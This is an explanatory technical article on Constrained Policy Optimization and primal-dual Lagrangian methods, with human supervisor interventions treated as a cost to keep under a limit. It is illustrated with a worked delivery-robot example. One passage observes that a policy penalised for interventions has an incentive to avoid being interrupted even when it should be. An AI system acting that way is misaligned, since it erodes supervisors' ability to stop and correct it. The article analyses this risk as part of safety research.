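# Constrained Policy Optimization and Penalties for Behaviour That Triggers Human Intervention

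## Reinforcement learning, cost limits and human intervention

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a program to do a task well while keeping some unwanted quantity, on average, under a set limit. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with machines that work around people in mind, such as factory robot arms, and tested it on simulated robots. The unwanted quantity can be anything that can be measured at each step, such as energy use, collisions or time spent in a forbidden area. It can also be the number of times a human supervisor has to intervene, and limiting that number pushes training towards behaviour that people seldom need to interrupt.

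Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of two routes on each run while a person watches and can stop it. The short route earns an average reward of 10, and the supervisor stops the robot with probability 0.4. The long route earns 6 on average, with a 0.02 probability of a stop. (Both averages include the stopped runs.) The operator will accept at most 0.1 interventions per run. If the robot always took the short route, it would cause four times as many interventions as the limit allows. It could stay well under the limit by always taking the long route, but it would give up an average of 4 units of reward per run. CPO addresses this sort of problem, where the aim is to earn more reward without exceeding the limit, but on longer runs. Runs in the published experiments lasted between 15 and 1,000 steps, with a choice at each step.

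### States, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online tutorial, defines the usual terms. A state $s$ is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an action $a$ is what the program does in that state. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing actions, with $\pi(a|s)$ the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$. A trajectory or episode, written $\tau$, is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The delivery robot makes only one decision per episode, so its policy is a single number, the probability of choosing the short route.

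After each step the environment returns a reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, a number that depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Many methods multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, which makes early rewards count for more and keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. If $r_t$ stands for the reward at step $t$, the average return under a policy is

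$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that makes $J(\pi)$ as large as possible. Achiam and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.995 in their experiments. At that setting a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Two more quantities describe how good things are along the way. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards if the policy $\pi$ makes all the choices. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and $\pi$ takes over after that. Their difference is the advantage,

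$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. If the delivery robot picks its route by tossing a fair coin, the value of the starting state is 8, the advantage of the short route is +2 and that of the long route is −2.

The policy gradient $g$ turns advantages into a direction for training. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which $J(\pi)$ changes when that parameter changes. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same tutorial, works up to a form based on the advantage. For undiscounted episodes one can write it as

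$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The algorithm runs the policy, estimates which actions turned out better than the policy's average, and shifts the parameters to make those actions more likely. For the coin-tossing robot, the gradient update makes the short route more likely. The supervisor affects this update only through any reward the robot loses when it is stopped.

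### The constrained Markov decision process

States, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a starting distribution together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on earlier history. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second kind of signal. In the notation of Achiam and colleagues there are cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$, each of which assigns a number to a transition $(s,a,s')$ just as the reward does, and a limit $d_i$ for each of them. If $c_{i,t}$ is the cost that $C_i$ assigns to step $t$, the expected cost of a policy is

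$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[c_{i,0} + \gamma c_{i,1} + \gamma^2 c_{i,2} + \cdots\right].$$

The limits cut the set of all policies $\Pi$ down to the allowed ones,

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi\in\Pi : J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for every } i\},$$

and the aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C} J(\pi).$$

Costs have values and advantages of their own, which follow the same definitions with $C_i$ in place of $R$. The delivery robot has one cost function, equal to 1 when the supervisor stops the run and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is simply the probability of a stop. The limit $d$ is 0.1. Under the fair coin the expected cost is 0.21, which is over the limit, and the short route has a cost advantage of +0.19. (For costs a positive advantage is bad news: the action is more costly than average.)

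The standard source for the theory is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. These sound more like objectives for communication networks than for robotics. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) call the constrained Markov decision process the prevalent formalism for reinforcement learning with safety requirements.

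Two results from Altman matter for CPO. First, a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time, but that policy may have to choose at random between actions. Without the constraints, there is always an optimal policy that picks a definite action in each state. Second, if the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, linear programming, a routine method for optimising under linear constraints, finds an optimal policy. Achiam and colleagues wrote CPO for larger problems where the transition probabilities are unknown. In their experiments, for example, a simulated four-legged robot has a state of 32 continuous numbers, and the algorithm receives no table of transition probabilities.

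A cost limit applies to an average over episodes, so a delivery robot can meet a limit of 0.1 even if the supervisor stops it on every tenth run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter kinds of constraint. One caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, and another must hold at every step. They note that CPO handles only limits on discounted sums. A limit on expected cost is unsuitable where even one bad event is too many. A smaller problem is that discounting reduces the weight of late interventions. With $\gamma$ at 0.995, an intervention at step 200 adds about 0.37 to the total instead of 1, so a discounted limit of 0.1 is looser than "one intervention in ten episodes" when interventions come late.

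### Blocking, taking over and stopping

"Intervention" covers at least three different acts, and they leave different data behind.

The supervisor may block a single action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program learn to play Atari games, which were slowed down so that the person could keep up. At each step the person saw the state and the proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and replaced the reward with a penalty. The episode then continued with the program still in control. The researchers recorded the state, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it at every step, and used these records to train a classifier that later took the person's place. The catastrophes were artificial ones, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift too near the bottom of the screen.

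Taking over control lasts longer. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, let a person seize the wheel or pedals of a simulated car and drive until the danger had passed. The executed action is

$$\hat a = I\,a_h + (1-I)\,a_n,$$

where $a_n$ is the policy's proposed action, $a_h$ the human's action and $I$ a flag that is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise. The log holds the state, the proposed action and the flag at each step and, during a takeover, the human's action too. This is a richer record than a block leaves, because it contains a stretch of competent driving out of trouble.

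Li and colleagues assign a cost only to the first step of a takeover, reasoning that the action at that step triggered it. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later method for automated driving, does the same. Assigning a cost to every step would give a long takeover many times the total cost of a short one, even though the policy may have made only one mistake in each.

The third kind of intervention is to stop the episode, as the delivery robot's supervisor does. This leaves the least informative record, with the states and actions up to the stop but no corrected action and no sign of what would have happened next. The record must also show whether the supervisor ended the run or the task ended naturally. A stop changes the return even if nobody attaches a cost to it, since the policy loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. Li and colleagues object that instant termination and reset are impractical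 in the real world. For example, a car that stops suddenly on a motorway is not yet safe.

All three can enter a CMDP in the same way if the action $a$ in the cost function is the proposed action and the supervisor is treated as part of the environment that responds to it. Saunders and colleagues describe the same idea from the program's side when they observe that frequent blocking in effect changes a game's transition function. This approach assumes that the supervisor reacts to the same state and action with the same probability throughout training, which isn't true of tired supervisors. Li and colleagues warn that frequent demands on a person's attention lead to wrong or late interventions.

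### Why interventions can serve as costs

Achiam and colleagues programmed the cost function in the CPO experiments. In one task, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe strip. In another, a robot earned reward for collecting apples and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it picked up, with a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 bombs per episode depending on the robot. A line of code can check either condition, and no human intervened.

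Many of the behaviours people want to prevent are hard to specify in code. A good driver, for example, overtakes, yields, brakes in an emergency and negotiates with other vehicles, and Li and colleagues consider it intractable to design a reward function by hand that produces all of this. Yet a passenger with a licence can usually tell within a second or two that a manoeuvre is going wrong. Saunders and colleagues make use of this ability to recognise bad behaviour. They let the supervisor's decisions define a catastrophe instead of defining it formally, because a hand-written detector would not scale to settings where accidents are diverse. By intervening, the supervisor labels behaviour as bad without having to describe it first.

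A more practical reason to assign a cost to interventions is to reduce human labour. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that human intervention can prevent every violation if the human always supplies the right action, but that the labour becomes prohibitive in complex environments. When interventions carry a cost, training works to reduce the need for them. Without that cost, a policy can earn reward while an expert keeps intervening, so training does little to reduce its reliance on the expert.

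Applying CPO to interventions therefore combines two originally separate lines of work. Constrained reinforcement learning provides methods for keeping an expected cost under a limit, but takes the cost function as given. Work on human intervention provides a signal from a supervisor, and has often given it to the learner as a penalty whose size somebody had to choose. The survey by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez lists keeping within constraints and accepting human intervention as separate meanings of "safe" reinforcement learning. The two can conflict, because a policy that treats intervention as a cost has some incentive to avoid being interrupted even when it should be.

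Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, combined cost limits with intervention in simulated driving. They wrote the problem as a CMDP in which the cost is the occurrence of an intervention and the limit is a set amount of intervention per episode. They solved it with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty on interventions during training, rather than with CPO. Their supervisor was a driving policy, which they assumed was already competent, rather than a person. It took control whenever it gave the learner's proposed action too low a probability.

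## Fixed penalties, cost limits and Lagrange multipliers

A simpler alternative to the adjustable penalty of Peng and colleagues is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time the supervisor steps in. The operator chooses the size of the penalty and finds out afterwards how many interventions it leads to. If the operator sets a cost limit instead, they choose the acceptable number of interventions and the algorithm finds the penalty.

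### A fixed penalty on the two routes

Let $p$ be the probability that the delivery robot takes the short route. Its average return and its probability of a stop are

$$J(p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_C(p) = 0.02 + 0.38p.$$

If the operator subtracts $\lambda$ units of reward for each stop, training maximises

$$J(p) - \lambda J_C(p) = 6 - 0.02\lambda + (4 - 0.38\lambda)\,p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best value lies at one end or the other. The line slopes upwards when $\lambda$ is below $4/0.38 \approx 10.53$, so the robot should always take the short route there and always take the long one when $\lambda$ is higher. A penalty of 10 therefore produces 0.4 stops per run, and a penalty of 11 produces 0.02. At exactly 10.53 every value of $p$ scores the same, so no penalty reliably produces the 0.1 stops per run that the operator would accept.

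Under the cost limit, $0.02 + 0.38p \le 0.1$, so $p$ can be at most $0.08/0.38 = 4/19$. The robot should therefore take the short route on about 21% of runs, for an average return of 6.84, which is 0.84 more than always taking the long route. This best allowed policy is random, as Altman's theory permits, but constrained problems seldom need much randomness. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a non-random one. With a single limit on interventions, randomising between two actions in one state is therefore enough.

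In a larger problem, raising the penalty usually produces a series of policies with fewer and fewer interventions, so a fixed penalty can get closer to the target than it does here. But it is hard to know which penalty to use. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque, a programmed cost, below 25%. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, the humanoid still used 28.5% torque. The same penalty brought the HalfCheetah down to 13.9%, but its reward fell from about 2,990 to slightly below zero.

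### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian puts the penalty and the limit into one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. With several limits, $L$ has one multiplier term for each. For a given $\lambda$, $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ over policies is the same as training with a fixed penalty.

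The dual function $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ gives the best score available at each price. It can never be lower than the best return within the limit, because any policy within the limit has $J_C(\pi) - d \le 0$ and so scores at least its own return. The dual problem is to find the price that makes this upper bound as low as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0} D(\lambda).$$

For the delivery robot, $D(\lambda)$ is $10 - 0.3\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 10.53 and $6 + 0.08\lambda$ above that. Its minimum is 6.84, at $\lambda = 10.53$, which equals the best return within the limit.

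The optimal multiplier also measures how much the best average return rises as the limit is loosened. For any limit $d$ between 0.02 and 0.4, the best return is $6 + 4(d - 0.02)/0.38$, which rises by 10.53 per unit of $d$. Loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would add about 0.105 to the average return. An operator who thinks an interruption does more harm than 10.53 units of reward can offset should tighten the limit.

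A limit of 0.5 would make no difference to the robot, which causes only 0.4 stops per run even if it always takes the short route. The optimal price is then zero. Complementary slackness is the general form of this observation,

$$\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best allowed policy and $\lambda^*$ the optimal price. Either the policy uses up the whole limit or the price is zero. The condition holds whenever the constrained problem and its dual have solutions with the same value.

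### When the two problems have the same value

In many optimisation problems, the dual's lowest bound stays above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that CMDPs with discounted sums have no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. The second requirement is called Slater's condition, and always taking the long route satisfies it here, with 0.08 to spare.

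The result is not obvious, because over many steps a policy's return is not a concave function of its action probabilities. Paternain and colleagues instead describe each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both linear in this measure, and the set of achievable measures is convex. So for any two policies, a third has a return and cost that are a weighted average of theirs. The best return, plotted against the cost limit, is therefore a concave curve. A straight line can touch such a curve at any point without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

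This proof covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can approximate any policy to within $\epsilon$, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error by a multiple of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and conclude that using a network makes almost no difference. That seems optimistic for long tasks, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 200 when $\gamma$ is 0.995, the setting in the CPO experiments. Paternain and colleagues also concede that commonly used networks often output only the mean and variance of an action, so these networks cannot approximate every policy.

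Slater's condition also matters in practice. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. The bound is the return given up by moving from the best allowed policy to some safer one, divided by the safer policy's margin below the limit. For the delivery robot this is $(6.84 - 6)/0.08$, or about 10.5, which equals the optimal multiplier. If the most careful policy only just meets the limit, the bound becomes very large. If the supervisor interrupts even that policy too often, no penalty is large enough to meet the limit, and the multiplier grows without end.

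The zero gap also depends on a single fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample with a positive gap, in which the policy must do well under the worst of several possible transition models. An operator who wanted an intervention limit to hold for every plausible supervisor would face this kind of problem.

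### Why the right price may not give the right policy

Even if the operator knows that the correct multiplier is 10.53, training with it doesn't produce the 21% policy, because every mixture of the two routes scores 6.84 on the Lagrangian. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. The best allowed policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but policies that break the limit or leave some of it unused may maximise it too.

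In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in the middle one. Choosing evenly between the two available moves in each region solves the problem. If the constraints are replaced with bonuses for visiting the outer regions, the agent either stays in one outer region permanently or returns to the middle as often as it can, depending on the size of the bonuses. When both bonuses equal the reward for the middle region, all policies score the same. Ding and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with the multiplier fixed at its optimum.

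### Adjusting the price during training

Primal-dual methods search for the policy and the price together. ("Primal" refers to the original problem, in which the unknown is the policy.) After each round of training, the algorithm measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the excess cost, falls when the policy is under the limit, and never goes below zero. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast it moves. Small steps are necessary because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact response to a fixed policy would be to jump to the maximum multiplier whenever the policy was over the limit and to zero whenever it was under. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

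In this example, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 5, and a delivery robot always adopts the best policy for the current multiplier. The short route exceeds the limit by 0.3, so the multiplier rises by 1.5 each round the robot takes it. The long route is 0.08 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.4 each round the robot takes that route instead.

| Round | Price at start | Route | Stops per run | Change in price |
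|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 0.40 | +1.5 |
| 8 | 10.5 | short | 0.40 | +1.5 |
| 9 | 12.0 | long | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | long | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| 13 | 10.4 | short | 0.40 | +1.5 |
| 14 | 11.9 | long | 0.02 | −0.4 |

The multiplier passes 10.53 at the end of the eighth round and then hovers around it. From round 9 the pattern repeats every 19 rounds, with 4 rounds on the short route and 15 on the long one. Over a cycle the robot averages exactly 0.1 stops and a return of 6.84, which is the constrained optimum. But no single round uses the optimal policy, and every short-route round breaks the limit. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 10.53, but the robot still switches between short-route and long-route rounds.

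Most proofs that primal-dual methods work have been about such averages. Lu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) that the usual guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which requires storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each use. Storing them takes a lot of memory when each policy is a neural network, and any one of them may badly exceed the limit. In practice people deploy the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

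Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier after training, so that it rises and falls with the observed costs. Their policy takes the multiplier's current value as an extra input. After a high-cost round, the delivery robot would take the long route for several rounds, until it had offset the excess cost. They prove that the long-run average costs then meet the limits with probability one and that the return is close to optimal, although their theorem concerns average rather than discounted rewards.

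Another remedy is to make a mixed policy the unique best response. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. With a bonus of one unit of reward per unit of entropy, the delivery robot's best response to a price $\lambda$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 0.38\lambda)}},$$

which changes smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The same update, still with a step size of 5, now raises the price steadily to about 14.0, and $p$ settles at 21%. (It approaches from above, so the robot is over the limit all the way there.) In larger problems the bonus also pulls the policy somewhat away from the true optimum. Lu and colleagues prove that their last policy converges with a single policy update per change of price, and Ding and colleagues had earlier proved similar results for a problem with one constraint. Ding and colleagues add that training against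 a slightly stricter limit can ensure that the last policy commits no violation at all. These are theorems about tables of states or simple function approximators, so they offer limited reassurance about deep networks.

### Learned multipliers in deep reinforcement learning

Learning the multiplier alongside the policy is the most common way to handle a cost limit, according to *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023). It requires few changes to existing algorithms. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are standard policy gradient methods that discourage large changes in the policy at each update. TRPO sets an explicit bound on the change, and PPO clips its objective so that moving further brings no extra gain. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the constrained version of PPO replaces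 the reward advantage with

$$A(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a),$$

where $A_C$ is the cost advantage. For the coin-tossing robot at a price of 5, the combined advantage of the short route is $2 - 5 \times 0.19 = 1.05$, and the update makes the short route more likely. At a price of 12 it is −0.28, and the update makes the short route less likely.

Tessler and colleagues' Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at each step and trains on the result, $r - \lambda c$, so a single network can estimate future reward and future cost together. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy, which lets the policy adapt to each value before $\lambda$ changes much. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the cost limit, assuming that gradient descent on the training cost never gets stuck at a policy outside it. They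 don't prove that the resulting policy is the best one within the limit.

Their torque experiments suggest that it can be far from the best. RCPO ended near the 25% limit on most of the robots, including the two for which a fixed penalty of 0.1 had worked badly. But the two-legged Walker2d used 24.6% torque with no penalty and earned a reward of about 3,360, so its multiplier should have been zero or close to it, by complementary slackness. RCPO finished at 25.2% torque with a reward of about 590. The 24.6% is a measured average and could be slightly wrong, which matters so close to the limit, but a small error would hardly explain the loss of more than 80% of the reward.

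### Damping the oscillation

With a slow multiplier, training may also go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty is large enough to matter. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treated this as a control engineering problem. The standard multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the cycle starts again.

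Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms. If $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, $I_k$ the running total (never below zero) and $\partial_k$ the latest increase in cost (zero if the cost fell), the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard method. The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost comes down. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit.

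The proportional term is the one that damps the oscillation, and the delivery robot shows how. Suppose that training moves $p$ gradually, at a rate equal to the slope $4 - 0.38\lambda$, instead of jumping to the best response. Let $u$ be the distance of $p$ from its optimum of 4/19. In continuous time the analysis of Stooke and colleagues then reduces to

$$\ddot u + 0.144\,\beta\,\dot u + 0.144\,\alpha\, u = 0,$$

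where $\alpha$ is the strength of the integral term, $\beta$ that of the proportional term, and dots stand for rates of change. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. Without the proportional term there is no friction, and $p$ swings around 21% indefinitely. Any positive $\beta$ makes the swings die out. The argument needs a policy that changes gradually. The robot in the table has only two policies to switch between, and no amount of damping would make it settle on a mixture.

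Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Costs came from contact with programmed hazards. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the standard multiplier made costs swing above and below the limit throughout training, and adding the proportional term removed most of the swings. A much larger $K_I$ also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues also divided the combined gradient by $1 + \lambda$ to prevent a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates.

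Later results are more mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO with an ordinary learned multiplier, even after considerable tuning. With several cost limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found only a narrow range of PID settings that kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) examines problems that change slowly during training, as an intervention cost would if the supervisor grew stricter or more tired. At the rates of change that caused the worst oscillations, PID control recovered only a fifth to a quarter of what the standard update lost.

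In all of these methods the multiplier carries over from one update to the next, so it partly reflects the costs of earlier policies. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to compute its multipliers afresh at every update, which avoids this dependence on earlier costs.

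## How CPO updates a policy

To set the right penalty weight at each update, CPO must predict, before running a new policy, how often the supervisor would stop it. The available data come only from the current policy. Testing each candidate would require a fresh batch of episodes (50,000 or 100,000 steps in the CPO experiments), and bad candidates would cause the interventions that the limit is meant to prevent. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the current policy's data to estimate how often the supervisor would stop a candidate, and consider only candidates close enough to the current policy for the estimate to be usable.

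### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The estimate starts from an exact identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Suppose a new policy $\pi'$ runs for an episode, and we add up the old policy's cost advantages for the actions that $\pi'$ takes. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals

$$c_t + \gamma V_C^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V_C^{\pi}(s_t),$$

which is the cost of the step plus the change in expected future cost. In the discounted sum, the value of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is the total cost of the episode minus the cost to be expected from the starting state under the old policy. Averaging over episodes gives

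$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The new policy's action probabilities are easy to obtain, because the network can compute them for any recorded state. Its state distribution is not, since nobody has run it yet. CPO uses the old policy's distribution $d^{\pi}$ instead, and predicts the new cost as

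$$L_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

For the delivery robot this prediction is exact. The robot makes only one decision, always in the same starting state, so changing its policy cannot change the state distribution. An error appears once there is a second decision. Suppose the short route now includes a crossing, where the supervisor stops the robot with probability 0.7 if it rushes and 0.1 if it waits. The current policy takes the short route on 50% of runs and rushes at 50% of the crossings, which gives 0.21 stops per run, as before. A candidate policy raises both percentages to 70%. Its true rate is 0.370 stops per run, but the prediction is 0.346, because it applies the extra rushing to the 50% of runs that reach the crossing under the current policy instead of the 70% that would reach it under the candidate.

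If the candidate raises both probabilities only to 0.6, the true rate is 0.284 and the prediction is 0.278. Halving the change cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.024 to 0.006. For small policy changes, the error in CPO's prediction is therefore much smaller than the actual change in cost.

### Bounding the error

The main theorem behind CPO limits how large this error can be. Let $\epsilon_C$ be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state:

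$$\epsilon_C = \max_s \left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right|.$$

The prediction goes wrong only because the new policy visits states in different proportions. Its error is therefore at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the total shift in those proportions. Achiam and colleagues prove a new bound on the shift:

$$\sum_s \left|d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right].$$

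$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. (When the robot goes from 50% to 70% on the short route, it is 0.2.) The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because one changed action can alter every state that follows. Putting the two steps together gives

$$J_C(\pi') \le L_C(\pi') + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right].$$

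The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's return. CPO uses these bounds, which are a special case of a theorem that allows any function of the state in place of the value function.

Earlier bounds of this kind, including the one behind TRPO, used the largest change in action probabilities in any state, which no algorithm can check in a large problem. The new bound uses the average change over the states that the old policy visits, which an algorithm can estimate from its own data. TRPO already limited an average in practice, so the new bound also better justified that approach.

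TRPO and CPO measure the change in a policy by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects it to total variation: $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For the robot's move from 50% to 70%, the KL divergence is 0.082 and the inequality gives 0.203, just above the true value of 0.2. An upper limit on the average KL divergence therefore also limits the error in the predicted cost.

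### The problem CPO solves at each update

One could build the error bound directly into the constraint and accept only policies whose predicted cost plus worst-case error stays within the limit. Starting from a policy within the limit, such an update would never exceed it and never lower the return. But the steps would be tiny. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.1 and one unit of cost to spare, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.0000005. CPO leaves out the worst-case term and uses a trust region of fixed size $\delta$, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01, about 20,000 times larger. Each update solves

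$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\\ \text{subject to}\;\;& J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d,\\ & \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta,\end{aligned}$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the current policy visits. If there are several cost limits, each adds a constraint of the same form. Without the cost constraint, this is the TRPO update.

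A trust region of 0.01 lets the coin-tossing delivery robot change its probability of taking the short route from 50% to anything between about 43% and 57%. The robot's stop rate is 0.21, and no policy in that range brings it down to the limit of 0.1, so CPO reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows. The probability falls to 43%, then 36%, 29% and 23%. At the fifth update the constrained optimum of 21% is within reach, so CPO moves there and stays. These figures assume exact advantages and an exact solution to each update problem. The robot trained with an adjustable multiplier kept switching between the two routes, but the robot trained with CPO settles on the mixture because CPO applies the cost limit as a constraint on each new policy, not only as a penalty in the objective.

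### How much the guarantee promises

Since the solution satisfies the cost constraint and stays in the trust region, the error bound gives a limit on how far it can exceed $d$:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.01 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each step costs either 0 or 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so the bound can only rule anything out if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. At the discount factor of the CPO experiments, 0.995, the multiple is about 5,600 and the maximum total is 200, so $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below about 0.036.

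It could be that small. $\epsilon_C$ is zero when the policy doesn't change and stays small if the policy changes only slightly in every state. But $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, whereas the trust region limits only an average, so a policy can change completely in a state it seldom visits. One such state is enough to make $\epsilon_C$ large. Nobody can compute the maximum for a robot with 32 continuous state variables, so an operator doesn't know how much excess the bound allows.

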